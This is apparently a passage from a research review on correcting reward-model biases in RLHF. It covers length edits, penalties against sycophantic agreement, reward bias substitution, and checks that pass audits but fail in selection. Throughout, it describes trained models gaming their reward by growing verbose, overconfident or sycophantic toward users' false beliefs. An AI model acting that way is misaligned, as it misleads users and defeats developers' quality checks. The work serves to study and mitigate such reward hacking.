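| Policy and reward model | Quality, n = 16 | Quality, n = 256 | Needlessly long, n = 16 | Needlessly long, n = 256 | Words, n = 16 | Words, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
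| Qwen3-4B, original | 4.84 | 4.96 | 65% | 65% | 246 | 265 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 4.97 | 4.97 | 55% | 59% | 221 | 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.16 | 4.43 | 70% | 74% | 263 | 267 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 4.39 | 4.49 | 57% | 62% | 225 | 225 |

The edit made the winners shorter at both values of n, but needless length still became more common as n grew. The edit's quality advantage also shrank, from 0.13 to 0.01 points for Qwen and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Llama. Under the normal model, it should have grown, because more quality is lost to a bias as n increases. Noise may explain this. With the edited reward model, Qwen's quality dipped to 4.85 at n = 64 before recovering, so differences of a tenth of a point probably mean little.

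Training with GRPO gave a clearer result for length. Training Qwen with the original reward model raised the share of needlessly long answers from 53% to 74%, while training it with the edited one raised the share to only 58%. Quality rose from 4.24 to 4.29 with the original and to 4.53 with the edited version. For Llama, the share of needlessly long answers rose from 66% to 70% with the original and fell to 55% with the edited version, while quality ended almost the same (4.02 and 4.01). These are single training runs tested on 100 prompts, so the evidence that the edit reduces verbosity is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality.

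### A penalty that stops a feature from growing

Some biases are harder to remove from a reward model this way. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference for agreeing with users, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or making some other trade-off.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* sets the more modest goal of preventing training from making sycophancy more common than it was in the reference policy. Of the policies that meet this condition, the paper finds the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. A developer can train this policy by subtracting a suitable penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief.

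The size of the penalty for a single prompt follows from the earlier formula for the change in agreement. There, m₁ and m₀ were the averages of exp(S/β) among agreeing and correcting answers, and agreement grew only if m₁ was larger. Subtracting λ from every agreeing answer divides m₁ by exp(λ/β), so the smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is already the smaller of the two.

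If agreeing adds b to the score and the answers are otherwise equally good, λ equals b and the penalty cancels the bonus. If agreeing also makes every answer worse by c, the penalty is b − c. The trained policy then agrees with false beliefs as often as the reference policy did, whereas an unbiased judge would have made it agree less often.

The right penalty can also depend on β. In the earlier construction, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 1% of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0. The right penalty there is 0.83 at β = 1 but only 0.19 at β = 0.5, so a developer who changes β must recalculate the penalty.

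The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. Suppose b is 0.5 and β is 0.1, so that the bonus multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 148. Without a penalty for agreeing, a policy that starts out agreeing 10% of the time would end up agreeing 94% of the time. If the detector misses a tenth of agreeing answers, the policy still ends up agreeing at least 62% of the time, however large the penalty, because training favors the agreeing answers that escape detection. Holding agreement at 10% requires a detector that catches at least a fraction 1 − exp(−b/β) of agreeing answers, which is 99.3% here. The required fraction rises as the KL penalty gets weaker, and false alarms would raise it further.

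### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias often redirects optimization toward another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version four times.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy on MMLU |
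|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 41% | 62% |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended. But accuracy fell by 15 points on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, while multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU held steady. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes.

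It is less certain that the reward for confidence replaced the reward for length. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure how strongly the reward model favored confidence in the trained policy's answers. The larger penalty also did more than cancel a bonus for length and amounts to a new bias toward short answers. The model's answers averaged 192 tokens before training and 204 after training without a penalty, so the original reward had hardly lengthened them, but the larger penalty cut them to 170.

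The additive model shows when substitution should happen. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the bonuses for bullets and confident wording have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, all independent. Best-of-16 then gains 1.18 points from quality, 1.18 from bullets and 0.29 from confident wording. If the developer removes the bonus for bullets, the gains become 1.58 from quality and 0.40 from confident wording. Confident wording is now the largest bias, and its gain has grown by a third because bullets no longer affect which response is selected. Group normalization strengthens it by the same factor, since removing the bullet bonus reduces the standard deviation that rewards are divided by. But the gain from quality also grows by a third, so removing an independent bias is still worthwhile.

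With ordinary training at a fixed β, independent features don't affect one another, so removing one bonus leaves the other feature where it was. Correlated features do affect each other. Lamparth and colleagues show that if length and confidence have a correlation of ρ among the reference policy's answers, then removing a bonus of a points per standard deviation of length changes average confidence by

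−ρa/β

standard deviations. They cite evidence that models hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain, which would make ρ negative. A bonus for length then also encourages hedging, and removing it makes answers more confident. With ρ = −0.3 and both a and β at 0.5, confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. The same formula applies to quality. If longer answers tend to be better, taking away the reward for length also takes away some of the pressure to write good answers.

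### Corrections that pass an audit and fail in selection

A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. Huang and colleagues' length correction nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length across all prompts, but not among answers to the same prompt. On general instructions, this within-prompt correlation grew in magnitude for three of the four strongest reward models, and on school mathematics it grew for all four. For one of these models, the share of within-prompt variance linked to length rose from 0.8% to 5.2% on general instructions. The fifth and oldest reward model improved on both sets of prompts.

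The correction fits one curve for score against length across all prompts. Some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive higher or lower scores, so the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences among answers to the same prompt. On general instructions, the answers selected with the correction won less than half the time against those selected without it for two reward models, won more than half the time for two others, and showed no clear difference for the fifth. On mathematics, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model. Fein and colleagues' edit, which compares long and short answers to the same question, reduced the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt for all five reward models on general instructions.

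Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has worked. They construct four reference policies with identical scores, features and true quality values in the audit data, but training on the corrected reward leads to outcomes ranging from genuine improvement to substitution to a fall in quality. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out the bad outcomes. They recommend running best-of-n or a short training run with the corrected judge, on at least two reference policies, and measuring quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy.

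### How much to subtract

Any correction that subtracts a bonus needs an estimate of b, and comparisons between different answers can't provide one without an assumption about quality. The usual assumption is that quality and the feature are uncorrelated. Xu and colleagues show that a correction based on this assumption treats as bias everything in the score that varies with the feature. If better answers also tend to have more of the feature, the correction subtracts real quality.

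In the normal model, a simple condition determines whether this does more harm than good. Let r be bσ_F/σ_Q and ρ the correlation between quality and the feature, and suppose both b and ρ are positive. After the correction, the score has no correlation with the feature, and best-of-n keeps √(1 − ρ²) of the possible quality gain. For correlations below about 0.7, this beats leaving the judge alone only if

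r > ρ / (1 − 2ρ²)

| bσ_F / σ_Q | The correction helps if the correlation is below |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.59 |

Xu and colleagues instead measured how many of the five best answers the judge recovered, and found a similar range. In their simulations, correction stopped helping at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. A small bias is therefore the riskiest kind to correct by assumption, because even a weak link between quality and the feature makes the correction worse than the bias. On a simulated unbiased judge, the correction lowered recall of the best answers from 86% to 79%.

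They offer two ways around the problem. A developer can collect trusted quality labels for a few answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. With at least ten labels, this test never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, though the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. The developer can instead use the paired test described earlier, in which the judge evaluates the same content in two styles.

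### Changes that leave b alone

A developer can avoid estimating b by reducing the spread of the feature. If every candidate has the same number of bullets, bullets can't affect which one wins, whatever b is. Stripping the formatting before the judge sees the answers does this, provided the layout doesn't carry information.

Length is harder to equalize without removing content, but the developer can discard the longest and shortest candidates. Suppose quality and the bonus for length are independent and vary equally. Keeping only the middle eight of 16 candidates by length cuts the variance of the bonus by a factor of about seven, so the bias share falls from 50% to about 12%. The quality gain rises slightly, from 1.25 to about 1.33 standard deviations, despite the smaller pool. But if the bonus varies only 0.3 times as much as quality, discarding half the candidates lowers the quality gain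 more than the bias did.

Capping the bonus helps most when the feature has a long tail. In the earlier example with an exponential bonus averaging half a point, quality gained 2.0 points at 10,000 candidates and the bias share was 63%. Capping the bonus at one point raises the quality gain to about 3.7 and lowers the bias share to about 10%. The cap has to apply to the bonus because squashing the total score into a fixed range leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same winner. Squashing restrains reinforcement learning, but it also limits the reward for quality.

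Harder prompts delay the crossover because they leave more quality to gain, unless they are so hard that small groups contain no right answer. In the right-or-wrong example with b = 0.2, the crossover came at 2 candidates for prompts the policy gets right 90% of the time, and at about 200 for prompts it gets right half the time. In GRPO, a developer can also drop groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which would have removed 72% of the push toward the feature in the earlier example.

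Weaker selection, through a smaller n or a larger β, doesn't change the bias share in the normal case, but reduces it when quality has a ceiling. With b = 0.2 and half of the answers right, best-of-16 has a bias share of 36%. If the developer instead draws answers one at a time and keeps the first that scores above 0.5, the kept answer is right 99.4% of the time. The bias share falls to 1.4% because the judge never ranks the right answers against one another.

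Stopping training early works for the same reason. In that example, the policy is right 96% of the time when 1/β reaches 3.1, and from then on the bonus grows faster than quality. Continuing to the crossover at 12.5 would add at most four percentage points of accuracy but quadruple the growth in the feature. Finding the stopping point requires a separate check of accuracy, because the judge's score keeps rising past that point.
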